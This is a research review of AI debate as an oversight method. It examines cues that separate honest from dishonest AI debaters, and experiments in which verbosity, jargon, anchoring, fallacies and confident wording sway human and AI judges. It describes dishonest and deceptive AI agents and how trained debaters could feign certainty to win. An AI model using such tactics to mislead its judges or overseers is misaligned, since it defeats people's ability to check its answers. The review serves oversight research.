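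Both reviews found that the most common problem in debates was how the honest side handled evidence. Michael and colleagues find this hopeful because better debaters should make fewer such mistakes, but they note that dishonest debaters would improve too.

### Stated reasons and real ones

People can be wrong about why they chose something. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. When Khan and colleagues gave human judges only a question and two answers, with no debate, the order of the answers also noticeably influenced which one they picked. The order had very little influence on judges who had read a debate, so having arguments to consider seems to have protected them from this bias. Reading a debate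 may not protect judges from being swayed by a confident tone, because the tone is part of the argument.

Judges filled in the explanations on Michael and colleagues' form after seeing the correct answer. A judge who has just learned that they were wrong will look for a mistake, while one who was right has little reason to suspect luck. Comments written during the debates are better evidence because the judges did not yet know the answer. In the debate on "The Cool War," the judge's final comment mentioned the evidence and the opponent's silence, but it began with a feeling that "the end twist" was that Pashkov had set the Cubans up, so the judge was partly guessing how a story like this would end.

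Even comments that judges write during a debate can leave out some of what influenced them. Earlier in that debate, the judge had raised the honest side's probability from 30% to 60% after the indignant "Judge are u serious?" and apologized for having missed the mention of arms. In the comment, the judge attributed the change to the correction. The transcript doesn't show whether a polite correction would have had the same effect. Judges also wrote these comments partly to pressure the debaters, not only to explain their thinking.

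The reviewers knew the correct answer and could search the whole story, and someone in that position will often find a better quote than the honest debater did. They might find one just as often in debates that the honest side won, but neither team reported checking. The four people who analyzed the errors for Michael and colleagues had also been debaters and judges in the experiments, which helped them understand what had happened but also meant that they shared the group's ideas about good debating.

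### Correct verdicts

The biggest gap in both reviews is that they cover only wrong verdicts. A cue that misled three judges may have helped many others. Suppose superficial behavior decided 17 of the 130 human debates that judges got right, as well as the three they got wrong. Relying on it would then have given the right answer in 17 of 20 debates, or 85%, which is about as accurate as the judges were overall. If it decided only three of the 130, it would have been right half the time, but the error table would be the same.

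More recent experiments have also collected reasons for correct verdicts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o, either in debates or in consultancies. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. They gave an opinion before and after each session and justified the final one in writing. The researchers kept 896 sessions, and final accuracy was 70% in debate and 60% in consultancy.

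Comparing judges' opinions before and after a session can reveal influences that they would not think to mention in their written justifications. Some judges started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong one. By the end, 39.5% of those with mainstream views still had the right answer, compared with 60.9% of the skeptics. The consultants had the same task with both groups, so a judge's existing beliefs seem to affect how easily a lone consultant can mislead them.

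In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, 245 of the 369 judges wrote down their reasons. Most of the themes the researchers found in those reasons had no clear link to accuracy.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined in more detail how AI judges reached their verdicts. In their version of debate, one AI model solves a programming or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution. A weaker model then acts as judge and decides whether the solution is correct. The judge can see the whole problem, so it can check the critic's objections itself.

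In three of the five pairings of debaters and judges tested, adding the critic made judges better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than they were in consultancy, mostly because they stopped approving wrong solutions. In the other two it made no difference. In transcripts from those two pairings, judges checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken, and they summarized the critic's disagreement instead of testing it. These judges used the disagreement itself as a cue, which wasn't very useful because the critics were hardly better than the judges at recognizing a wrong solution.

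An AI judge's written reasoning may also leave out what decided the verdict, but a transcript can show whether the judge worked through a test case. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts as well as wrong ones. In one of the weaker pairings, they classed between 30% and 75% of the judge's correct rejections as "lucky." Accuracy figures count those rejections as successes, and a review limited to wrong verdicts would have missed them.

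## How honest and dishonest debaters differ in real transcripts

Researchers know which side had the correct answer in every debate they ran, so they could measure a cue's validity simply by counting how often each side showed it and subtracting. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues published many figures on how their debaters wrote, but broke them down by format and model, not by honest and dishonest side, so there are no validity figures from these debates for the number of quotes, length, specificity, tone or debater confidence. For concessions, there is only a remark that some happened often. The rest of the evidence comes from averages over both sides, from single advisers, and from games and group discussions that resemble debate.

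### Quotes

The table shows how many characters of new story text, out of a possible 500, Michael and colleagues found in each round, and how much of the quoted text repeated earlier quotes.

| Format | New quoted characters per round | Repeated quotes | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultancy | 402 | 2% | 74% |
| Human debate | 362 | 3% | 84% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 169 | 26% | 80% |
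| GPT-4 debate | 127 | 35% | 78% |

Human consultants quoted the most, and their judges did worst. The difference in quoting between human consultants and human debaters is larger than it looks, because the debate figure combines two people, who quoted about 181 characters each on average. Consultancies also lasted longer, averaging 4 rounds compared with 2.7 for debates. By the end, judges had seen 5.8% of the story in human consultancies and 3.5% in human debates.

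Extra quotes are of limited use when a dishonest consultant chooses them. In their own consultancies, Khan and colleagues found that dishonest consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that would disprove it. When judges asked for contrary evidence, they usually did not get it.

The table doesn't show whether the honest side of a debate quotes more than the dishonest side, because every figure averages over both. Neither do the statistics that Khan and colleagues collected from debates between two copies of the same model. In those debates, stronger debaters used more verified quotes, and longer ones. Each model used more of them when the researchers picked its best argument from several or had it revise its arguments after criticism. Weaker debaters repeated themselves more and invented more quotes. Claude models quoted most often but kept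 their quotes short, and they were less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, so the number of quotes was not a reliable sign of skill.

These patterns could help a judge guess which model is debating, but they do not help when both debaters are copies of the same model, because the two are equally skilled and one is still defending the wrong answer.

AI judges did better when Khan and colleagues showed them only the quotes, which suggests that the honest side has better passages to choose from. But those passages aren't necessarily more numerous or longer. In 26% of the wrong verdicts in debates, reviewers noted that the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. An honest debater in that position may have less to quote than an opponent who can point to a misleading line.

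### Concessions and slow replies

Khan and colleagues' AI debaters and consultants often conceded when they had to argue for the wrong answer. This is the clearest difference between the honest and dishonest sides, and the researchers tried to remove it. They called it a self-defeating bias and did not say how often it happened.

Admitting a mistake, as the honest debater did in "Jupiter's Joke," is different from giving up the whole answer. A debater with the correct answer has little reason to give it up, so a judge can be nearly certain that a debater who does so is dishonest. But concessions may be too rare for this cue to improve overall accuracy much. If dishonest debaters conceded in 10% of debates and honest debaters never did, a judge relying only on this cue would be right in those debates but would have to guess in the rest, for an overall accuracy of 55%.

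Khan and colleagues made concessions rarer by rewriting the debaters' instructions and by using the most tempting wrong answer to each question, since models seldom refused to defend an answer that the story didn't clearly rule out. Best-of-N should remove many of the remaining concessions, because a speech that concedes is unlikely to be the most convincing of 16. Candidate speeches for the wrong answer did vary more in how convincing the selecting model rated them, so the dishonest side had more bad speeches to discard.

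Any debater trained on judges' verdicts will learn to stop conceding, because a debater who concedes loses. Concessions are much easier to eliminate than a lack of good evidence, since a debater loses nothing by not conceding. Michael and colleagues suspected that AI systems were weak at defending wrong answers partly because developers had trained them to be helpful and honest. If so, the concessions came from that training. A deceptive model would not make them, so a judge who had learned to wait for a concession would miss the most dangerous cases.

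In the human experiments, dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, probably because it is harder to build a case against the text. Michael and colleagues therefore had the interface withhold both speeches until both debaters had finished, so judges could not use this cue either. They gave no figures for the delay, but it is one of the few differences between honest and dishonest debaters that anyone has reported from human debates.

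### Debater confidence

Researchers have measured debater confidence in several ways, but not by comparing how sure honest and dishonest debaters sound to a judge.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten AI models. After each of three speeches, the models privately bet between 0 and 100 on their own victory. The average bet should have been 50, since only one side can win. It was 72.9 after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3 by the end, even though the models had read their opponents' arguments. When models debated copies of themselves and knew their chance of winning was 50%, their average bet still rose from 50 to 57.1.

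These policy questions had no correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether confidence correlated with correctness. It also could not show whether confidence correlated with winning, because the AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

The bets show how hard it would be to use confidence as a cue. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up at least 75% sure of winning. If debates with a correct answer went the same way, a judge who voted for whichever side was at least 75% sure would have to flip a coin in those 61.7%. Even if the cue were right in all the other debates, accuracy could not exceed about 69%. The judge could compare the exact numbers instead, but the models' numbers varied little. Prasad and Nguyen compared the models' opening bets with the estimates of college debaters in an older study. The students were also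 overconfident, at 65% on average, but their estimates had a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with about 8 for the models.

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability a model assigns to each word or piece of a word as it writes, rather than the model's descriptions of itself. High probabilities can indicate confidence. In the experiment, one AI agent argued for a score for a student's essay, another criticized the argument, and a third model rated the reasoning of both. Confidence had an average correlation of 0.335 with the rated quality of the first agent's reasoning, but only 0.177 with the critic's. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried many ways of summarizing the probabilities and reported the strongest correlations.

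Confidence was better at revealing serious failures such as invented evidence. Given one speech with such a failure and one without, the best measure would rank them correctly about 80% of the time for the first agent and 63% for the critic. The critic also wrote less confidently than the first agent through most of its response. This makes debaters harder to compare, because a side could look less sure simply because it spends its speech attacking. Keramati and colleagues propose testing whether confidence predicts correct final answers, but they report no results. A judge who reads only the text cannot see the probabilities used to measure confidence.

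Figures on correctness are available for a more cooperative kind of debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and none has to defend a wrong answer. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents checked whether source texts supported statements. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 53.5% of the time in the first round and 60.6% in the second. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those given with 60% to 70% confidence.

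*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found an even weaker connection between confidence and correctness. Before the agents communicated, the correlation was between 0.02 and 0.17, depending on the model. After they communicated, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank. On one set of hard arithmetic problems, the model Ministral averaged 98% confidence but got 14% right. In more than half of the teams of Ministral or Qwen models, every agent gave the same confidence, so a judge couldn't use it to choose between them.

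An agent that gives a wrong answer in these experiments does so by mistake, so it has no cue to sound less sure. A dishonest debater who has read the story may know that the answer is wrong. That knowledge could lead the debater to hedge or to feign certainty, so figures from cooperative discussions may not apply to dishonest debaters.

### Arguing for what a model believes

A debater with the wrong answer may sincerely believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore studied belief separately from correctness. They asked four AI models about moral dilemmas and contested opinions, repeating and rewording each question, and kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other on both sides of every question before a weaker AI judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended the view they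 had expressed earlier.

The researchers also had GPT-5 compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view, without telling GPT-5 which was which. GPT-5 consistently found the arguments against the model's view clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence and examples and to attack the opponent more. A judge who relied on clarity or the amount of evidence would therefore have leaned toward the side the debater did not believe.

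Carro and colleagues suggest that the effort of lying may produce longer and more elaborate arguments, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. A model may also produce such arguments simply because its position is difficult to defend. The better-rated arguments won less often, which is odd under either explanation.

The judge's own opinions could explain this. When both sides spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing. Carro and colleagues took this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a great deal. If the judge shared most of the debaters' moral views, debaters would win more often when defending those views, however well they argued. The higher Elo ratings would then be weak evidence that sincere arguments are more persuasive.

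The study also gives a reason not to treat a model's choice of side as evidence of what it believes. Models that could choose often switched to the judge's side when they had a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them, but rarely switched without that description.

None of the questions had a correct answer, so the results concern sincerity, not truth. A sincere debater should also be correct when it is well informed, as it usually is when it can read the story. But a debater that sincerely believes something false would show the cues of sincerity while defending the wrong answer.

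### Persuasion strategies of correct and incorrect advisers

Rahman and colleagues come closer to measuring validity, because they compared consultants arguing for correct answers about COVID-19 with consultants arguing for incorrect ones. They had two AI models check the consultants' writing for a list of persuasion strategies, and counted a strategy only if both models found it. The table gives the percentage of claims on which consultants used each strategy.

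| Strategy | Skeptical judges: correct consultant | Skeptical judges: incorrect consultant | Mainstream judges: correct consultant | Mainstream judges: incorrect consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting conflicting evidence | 52% | 43% | 56% | 48% |
| Offering alternative explanations | 29% | 30% | 25% | 35% |
| Encouraging critical thinking | 15% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Pointing to harm | 3% | 6% | 5% | 10% |
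| Pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies | 3% | 1% | 0% | 2% |

Correct consultants presented conflicting evidence more often, while incorrect ones appealed more often to critical thinking. Incorrect consultants may do this because they lack good evidence and have to raise doubts about the evidence there is. Emotional strategies such as building rapport, encouraging empathy and telling stories were rare, so the comparison provides little evidence about tone.

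The differences are too small to help a judge much. The formula for a single cue applies here too, since about half of the consultants were correct. A judge who believed every consultant that presented conflicting evidence, and disbelieved the rest, would be right about 54% of the time, while the human judges in the study were right in 60% of consultancies. The differences may also be partly due to chance. If each percentage comes from about 110 sessions, as the session counts suggest, correct consultants presented conflicting evidence about 8.5 percentage points more often than incorrect ones for both groups of judges combined, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 18.

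For debates, Rahman and colleagues report only combined percentages for the two sides, with conflicting evidence rising to 67%. They do mention that incorrect debaters, like incorrect consultants, encouraged critical thinking more often than correct ones. Conflicting evidence is more common in debates because a debater has an opponent to contradict, but this increase makes the strategy less useful for telling the two sides apart.

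### Length, specificity and tone

Khan and colleagues asked for speeches of about 100 words and rejected any that were much shorter or longer, so length could hardly distinguish the two sides in their experiments. Michael and colleagues allowed more variation in their debates, but the published figures combine both sides, who together used 1,319 of the 1,500 characters available in each round.

The clearest comparison of a truthful and a deceptive AI comes from a detective game. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), members of the public questioned two AI agents about an incident such as a stolen password. One agent had instructions to tell the truth and the other had permission to lie. In 415 completed games, all in Italian, the deceptive agent tended to give shorter, more hedged and less helpful answers. A simple rule based on these differences identified the deceptive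 agent 75.6% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the players.

A single cue would need a validity of about 51 percentage points to match the rule's accuracy. The players could see everything the rule used, so they had good cues but mostly failed to use them. In lens model terms, *R*ₑ was high and *G* was low. A judge who treated long answers as padding and hedging as a sign of honesty would have done worse than chance.

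The game differs from a debate in ways that probably made the deceptive agent easier to catch. That agent had done something wrong and had reason to avoid discussing it, so short, unhelpful answers were natural, whereas a dishonest debater has to argue for its position. The agents also never saw each other's answers. In a debate, a dishonest side can see that its opponent is writing more and lengthen its own answers.

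The transcripts from the human debates are public, and researchers have reused them, but apparently not to count how often honest and dishonest debaters use each cue. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 569 examples from them. Training it to predict the correct answer made it a better judge, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it a worse one. The researchers had to delete the judge's last comment from each transcript because judges often wrote which way they were leaning, which would have given the answer away.

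The transcripts evidently contain something that helps predict the correct answer and that GPT-3.5 had not been using. It could be a cue, such as length or hedging, or evidence that GPT-3.5 had not understood well. Training a second model on only word counts, hedges and the number of quotes would help show which. Specificity would be harder to include because someone would first have to decide what counts as a detail.

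### Cues that go with winning

Far more is known about which cues go with winning than about which go with honesty, because verdicts are easier to obtain than correct answers. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) examined how the outcomes of human debates relate to style and content, measuring hedges, emotional language, appeals such as "please" and "urge," and how far debaters took up their opponents' points. Results like these describe what persuades an audience, but a cue can persuade without indicating which debater is honest.

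Suppose that only one side sounds confident in 40 out of 100 debates, the honest side in 20 and the dishonest side in the other 20. Confidence then has a validity of zero. The judge picks the honest side in all of the first 20, but picks the dishonest side in 8 of the second 20 because it sounds confident. If the judge is right in 52 of the remaining 60 debates, overall accuracy is 84%, as in the human debates. Yet the confident side wins 28 of the 40 debates where only one side sounds confident, or 70%.

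Now suppose the judge ignores confidence and is right 84% of the time whichever side is confident, but the confident side is the honest one in 30 of the 40 debates. The confident side wins about 27 of them, or 67%. These two situations would be hard to tell apart by looking only at who won, although confidence misleads the judge in the first and would be a useful clue in the second.

Recording which side was correct would distinguish the two. An experiment like the one by Liu and colleagues would also distinguish them, but it would measure reliance, and measuring validity would still require a count by side. That count would depend on how the researchers produced the debates. Khan and colleagues used best-of-N, so their transcripts show how the two sides differ after both have dropped many of the speeches that would have lost them the debate.

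## Experiments that change the presentation and keep the evidence

To find out how much judges rely on a cue, researchers have to show the same case to two groups of people, present it differently to each, and compare the verdicts. Liu and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind on AI debates.

### Sixty-eight debates about four mysteries

The debates are about four short detective stories. In "The Diamond Necklace," a necklace disappears from a rich woman's bed during a party. The honest side accuses the thief, Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The dishonest side accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. In each story, the wrong suspect was the innocent character whom readers of the original mystery had found most suspicious, so the dishonest side had a plausible case.

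AI models wrote all the speeches. Each side retold the facts that favored it, then accused its suspect, then answered the other side. Neither side could invent facts. Liu and colleagues produced one ordinary debate for each story. They then had one side's accusation and rebuttal rewritten to exploit a known weakness in human judgment and left the other speeches unchanged.

The experiment used four manipulations. Verbosity made the speeches longer. Jargon replaced ordinary words with technical or legal ones, so a witness's mistake about the time could become a "localized temporal inconsistency." In anchoring, the debater picked one fact from the opening and kept measuring everything else against it. The fallacy manipulation built the argument around one of seven common errors, such as pretending that there are only two possible explanations. Each of the four stories had one ordinary debate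 and 16 manipulated ones, with two versions of each manipulation on each side, for a total of 68 debates.

Each participant judged one debate without seeing the story. They had to open the speeches in order and wait before moving on, and they earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they picked the real culprit. Of 400 people, the researchers excluded two who failed a question about the story and 29 who read faster than 400 words a minute. The researchers had not preregistered the reading-speed limit. That left 297 judges of manipulated debates and 72 judges of ordinary ones.

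### Why both sides received every manipulation

Suppose the researchers had given jargon only to the honest side, and judges had picked that side 60% of the time. The jargon might have persuaded them, or they might have seen that the honest side had better evidence. Giving the same jargon to the dishonest side in other debates separates the two explanations. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a web page about the project, describes this as checking whether the winner changes when an advantage moves from one side to the other.

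In lens model terms, every manipulation in this design has zero validity, because honest and dishonest debaters use it equally often. A judge who ignores a manipulation will choose the manipulated side about half of the time, however good they are at solving mysteries, so a higher rate indicates that the judge is relying on the manipulation as a cue.

Judges chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when that side was manipulated and 49.7% of the time when its opponent was, a difference of about 17 percentage points. The average shift toward the manipulated side is half that difference, or 8.6 points (*p* = .002, 95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

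Overall accuracy was about 51% with or without the manipulations, since they helped the honest side as often as they hurt it. But the published figures imply that judges were right roughly 60% of the time when the honest side had the manipulation and 43% when the dishonest side had it. If only dishonest debaters used these techniques, judges would do worse than chance on these stories.

Judges were also right only 51% of the time, so they could barely solve the mysteries from the debates. People with little information may rely more on presentation than the judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, who were right well over 80% of the time. The confidence interval does not cover this uncertainty, because it accounts for the choice of judges but not the choice of the four stories.

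When neither side was manipulated, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Manipulating the first speaker did not raise that rate, while manipulating the second speaker lowered it by about 21 percentage points. Manipulating the second speaker may have been more effective because its rewritten rebuttal was the last thing judges read before deciding. The difference could also be due to chance. Only 72 judges saw unmanipulated debates, so the true rate for those debates could be anywhere from about 60% to 81%, and at the lower end the manipulations would have helped both speakers about equally.

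### What the four manipulations changed

Liu and colleagues also estimated the effect of each manipulation separately.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift toward the manipulated side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Gave an additional reason, with facts to support it | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one fact from the opening | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
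| Jargon | Put ordinary facts in technical or legal language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Built the argument around a reasoning error | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of these results is statistically significant alone, and a test for differences between them found no significant difference (*p* = .956), so their order in the table means very little. About 75 judges saw each manipulation. Based on the margins of error here, reliably detecting a shift of 8.6 points would take roughly 250 judges per manipulation.

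The verbosity result is the largest, but it does not show that people prefer longer speeches, because the verbose debater's two extra sentences gave a second reason for suspecting someone and backed it up with facts. A judge who has not read the story may sensibly favor the side that gives two reasons over the side that gives one. The other three manipulations average 7.8 points, and a rough calculation suggests that their combined effect would still be statistically significant.

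Fallacies also involve more than presentation, because judges are supposed to assess whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. A judge who accepts a false choice between two explanations has failed to check the argument. Anchoring changes how much attention a fact receives. Only jargon leaves the facts and reasoning alone and changes just the wording. The evidence that jargon by itself sways debate judges is an estimated effect of 7.2 points, and the true effect could easily be zero.

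Research outside debate gives some reason to expect presentation to have an effect. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo and a doctoral student studied 6,700 participants to examine whether jargon makes scientific explanations more satisfying. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025) quotes Lombrozo saying that jargon "can support illusions of understanding."

The researchers' selection of debates probably made the shift larger. They showed each manipulated debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6-point shift therefore reflects more persuasive uses of jargon, anchoring and the other techniques, and debaters who happened to write this way might gain less. The selected versions may still be the relevant ones for AI safety, because a debater trained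 to win will also drop whatever fails to persuade its judge. In this experiment, the speeches selected by testing on AI judges also worked on people.

The effect is probably also exaggerated because the opponent's speeches stayed the same in every version. The opponent could not point out that a "localized temporal inconsistency" is just a wrong time, or that the debater had ignored a third explanation. Judges could not ask questions either. The experiment therefore measures how much presentation sways people when nobody objects to it, whereas the main advantage of debate is supposed to be that an opponent can object.

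### Longer speeches

Khan and colleagues compared arguments of about 100 words with arguments of over 300, collecting 578 verdicts from human judges on 32 questions. Accuracy in debate stayed in the same high range as in their other experiments. In their next experiment, they gave consultants twice as many words as each debater, to check whether debate had beaten consultancy only because its transcripts were longer, and debate still won.

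This suggests that judges do not need long arguments to reach the right answer, at least when debaters can quote the story. But both sides always had the same length limit, so we can't tell from this whether judges prefer the longer of two speeches. Liu and colleagues made one side's argument longer, but they also gave that side more evidence.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, came closer to isolating the effect of length, though they didn't study debates. They showed people an AI model's explanation of its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one part, 179 people saw explanations with three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. More certain wording also raised their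 confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording to the probability the model assigned to its answer, so that it sounded sure only when it was likely to be right. People became better at recognizing correct answers, because they were already relying on how sure the model sounded and that cue was now valid. A debater trained to win has an incentive to sound sure even when it is likely to be wrong, since sounding unsure would lose it votes whenever judges rely on confidence.

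Simply adding an explanation can have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an explanation with an AI system's answer were more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the answer was wrong, 17.2% of people who saw an explanation answered correctly, a smaller share than among those who saw none. The explanations also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question.

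These people heard from only one AI system. The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that an opponent limits unwarranted confidence. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a session, confidence rose by 20.0% in consultancy and 9.9% in debate. But even if an opponent makes judges less confident overall, a longer speech may still have an advantage. Testing that would require a debate in which both sides present the same evidence but only one repeats itself at length.

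### Judges who noticed, and judges who were sure

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked judges whether they had noticed bias in how the debaters argued. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said yes, as did 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Many judges therefore saw bias that the researchers had not introduced. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also identified the type of manipulation. Judges recognized verbosity most often, at 21%, compared with about 8% for each of the other manipulations.

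The 88 judges who named the right side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest (*p* = .014). Noticing a manipulation may have helped them resist it. But judges answered this question after picking a winner, and those who had just rejected a debater's case had a reason to call that debater biased. Asking before the verdict would establish which judgment came first, but it would also make judges more wary.

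Judges who correctly named the side that used a manipulation were about as accurate about the culprit as everyone else (52% compared with 51%). Honest debaters used the manipulations as often as dishonest ones, so recognizing one didn't help judges tell who was telling the truth. Ignoring a useless cue helps only if a judge has something better to rely on, and most of these judges apparently did not.

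Experience did not protect people either. Those who said they were familiar with the technique in their debate followed it as often as those who were not. People who were very familiar with detective stories and puzzles were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who were not, a barely statistically significant difference.

The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Of the 369 judges, 107 rated their confidence at six or seven on a seven-point scale, and this group was right less than half of the time. More confident judges were slightly more likely to have chosen the manipulated side, with the odds rising by 19% for each point on the scale (*p* = .048).

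A newer experiment found the reverse. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life." The AI debaters had up to 100 words per turn, and the researchers ran each debate in both speaking orders. Before reading anything, judges said which of two statements they believed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy after consultancy was near 50%. Part of the rise from debate may only reflect the low starting point, since judges who forgot their first impressions and guessed would also have reached 50%.

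In this experiment, confidence did help identify correct verdicts. Of the judges who had read a debate on the statement they were judging, including those who later discussed it with others, 61.3% were right. Among those who were at least 75% confident, 74.0% were right.

The difference more likely comes from the choice of questions than from the absence of planted manipulations, since Liu and colleagues' judges were also right only about half the time in ordinary debates. Detective stories contain false trails meant to make readers confidently suspect the wrong person, and the researchers picked the most tempting innocent suspect for each debate. A judge who feels sure in that setting may have fallen for the false trail. Claims about technology contain fewer deliberate traps, though people can still hold mistaken beliefs about them.

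### Two findings that depend on the stories

Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In ordinary debates the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. They interpret both gaps as an advantage for the first speaker. Speaking order would then itself be a cue that neither debater can control.

But each story had a fixed speaking order. The honest side always spoke first in "The Diamond Necklace" and "Our Quarterback Is Missing" and always spoke second in the other two. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 66% and 72% in the first pair, and 51% and 29% in the second. The honest side may have won more often in the first pair because it spoke first, or because those mysteries were easier. Two stories in each group are too few to tell which. Running every story in both orders, as Carro and colleagues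 did with their debates, would have separated the two explanations.

The fixed order doesn't undermine the 8.6-point shift. Both sides of every story received the same manipulations equally often, so any advantage from speaking first or having an easier case cancels out.

Judges whose written explanations mainly cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as a suspect's opportunity or suspicious behavior. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges toward physical evidence might help them.

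Nearly all of that advantage comes from one story, "The Diamond Necklace," in which dents in the carpet solve the mystery. Judges of that debate who cited physical evidence were right 85% of the time. Those who didn't were right 25% of the time, and they often erred because the Colonel's pockets impressed them. In "Our Quarterback Is Missing," judges who cited physical evidence were right 63% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. Only three judges cited it in the remaining two stories. An instruction to look for physical evidence would have pointed judges of the necklace debate to the answer, but it probably would have done little for judges of the other stories.

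Judges who cited physical evidence were also swayed by the manipulations. In manipulated debates, they sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time. The presentation can determine which evidence seems important to a judge, who then cites that evidence as the reason for the verdict.

### Warnings, checklists and extra judges

The simplest remedy would be to warn judges about these techniques before they read a debate. The lower figure among judges who recognized the manipulated side suggests this might help, but familiarity with a technique made no difference, and almost half of the judges of ordinary debates already thought they saw bias. A warning might make judges distrust more debaters without helping them identify the manipulative ones. Liu and colleagues also cite misinformation research in which general warnings and labels for AI-written text were not enough.

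Asking people to focus on accuracy can even make jargon more effective. When Huang and Wang (2024) tested messages correcting false claims about climate change, jargon made the messages less effective for readers with no particular aim, but more effective for those asked to focus on accuracy. Those readers thought harder about the message and found it more credible. The information was correct, so trusting the jargon did them no harm. A debate judge who takes technical language as a sign of expertise could be just as careful and still trust the wrong side.

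Giving judges more time has a similar problem if they use it to find support for what they already think. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recommend testing whether extra time helps or hurts people who start with the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues propose a checklist on which judges rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they choose a winner. The idea comes from research on courtroom judges, which found that such aids made different judges' decisions more alike. But judges who agree can still be wrong, and nobody has yet reported whether a checklist makes human judges of AI debates more accurate or less swayed by presentation.

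Before using any debate in the experiment, the researchers had an AI model score both sides out of five on clarity, organization, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. Each side needed at least 27 of the 30 points. Speeches deliberately built around fallacies passed, even though the argumentation score included logic. A debater with full marks in everything else could pass with two out of five for argumentation, so adding up scores this way lets good presentation make up for bad reasoning. Requiring a minimum score for logic would prevent that, provided the person or model doing the scoring could recognize the fallacy.

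More evidence supports using several judges. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges added nothing to what they had learned from the debate. Khan and colleagues had earlier pooled up to six human verdicts per question, which raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

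A majority vote can correct mistakes that differ from one judge to another, such as overlooking a quotation, but it can magnify a mistake that judges tend to share. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 58.6% of judges chose the manipulated side. If each judge independently had that chance of choosing it, a panel of three would choose it by majority vote 63% of the time, and a panel of seven 68%.

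## How length, quotes and confident wording sway AI judges

Training debaters takes more verdicts than people can supply. Khan and colleagues needed over a thousand hours of paid work to collect 6,476 human judgments. Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges using 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. Developers therefore train debaters with rewards from an AI judge, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, so the debaters learn whatever persuades that judge.

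What persuades AI judges may not persuade people. Khan and colleagues rated debaters with Elo, a score computed from wins and losses. With AI judges, a version of Claude 2.1 scored 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 scored −60, which means the Claude debater should win about 69% of debates between the two. When people judged debates between copies of the same model, the results were nearly the same for both models. The researchers took this as a sign that people and AI judges rank debaters differently.

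### Longer speeches and marked quotes

Khan and colleagues suspected their AI judge of verbosity bias after they let debaters revise their speeches in response to criticism. The revised speeches won more often, but they were also much longer. To test the effect of length directly, they held a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each debated at 100, 200 and 300 words per speech. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, which covered 291 questions, and the debaters' Elo ratings rose with word count.

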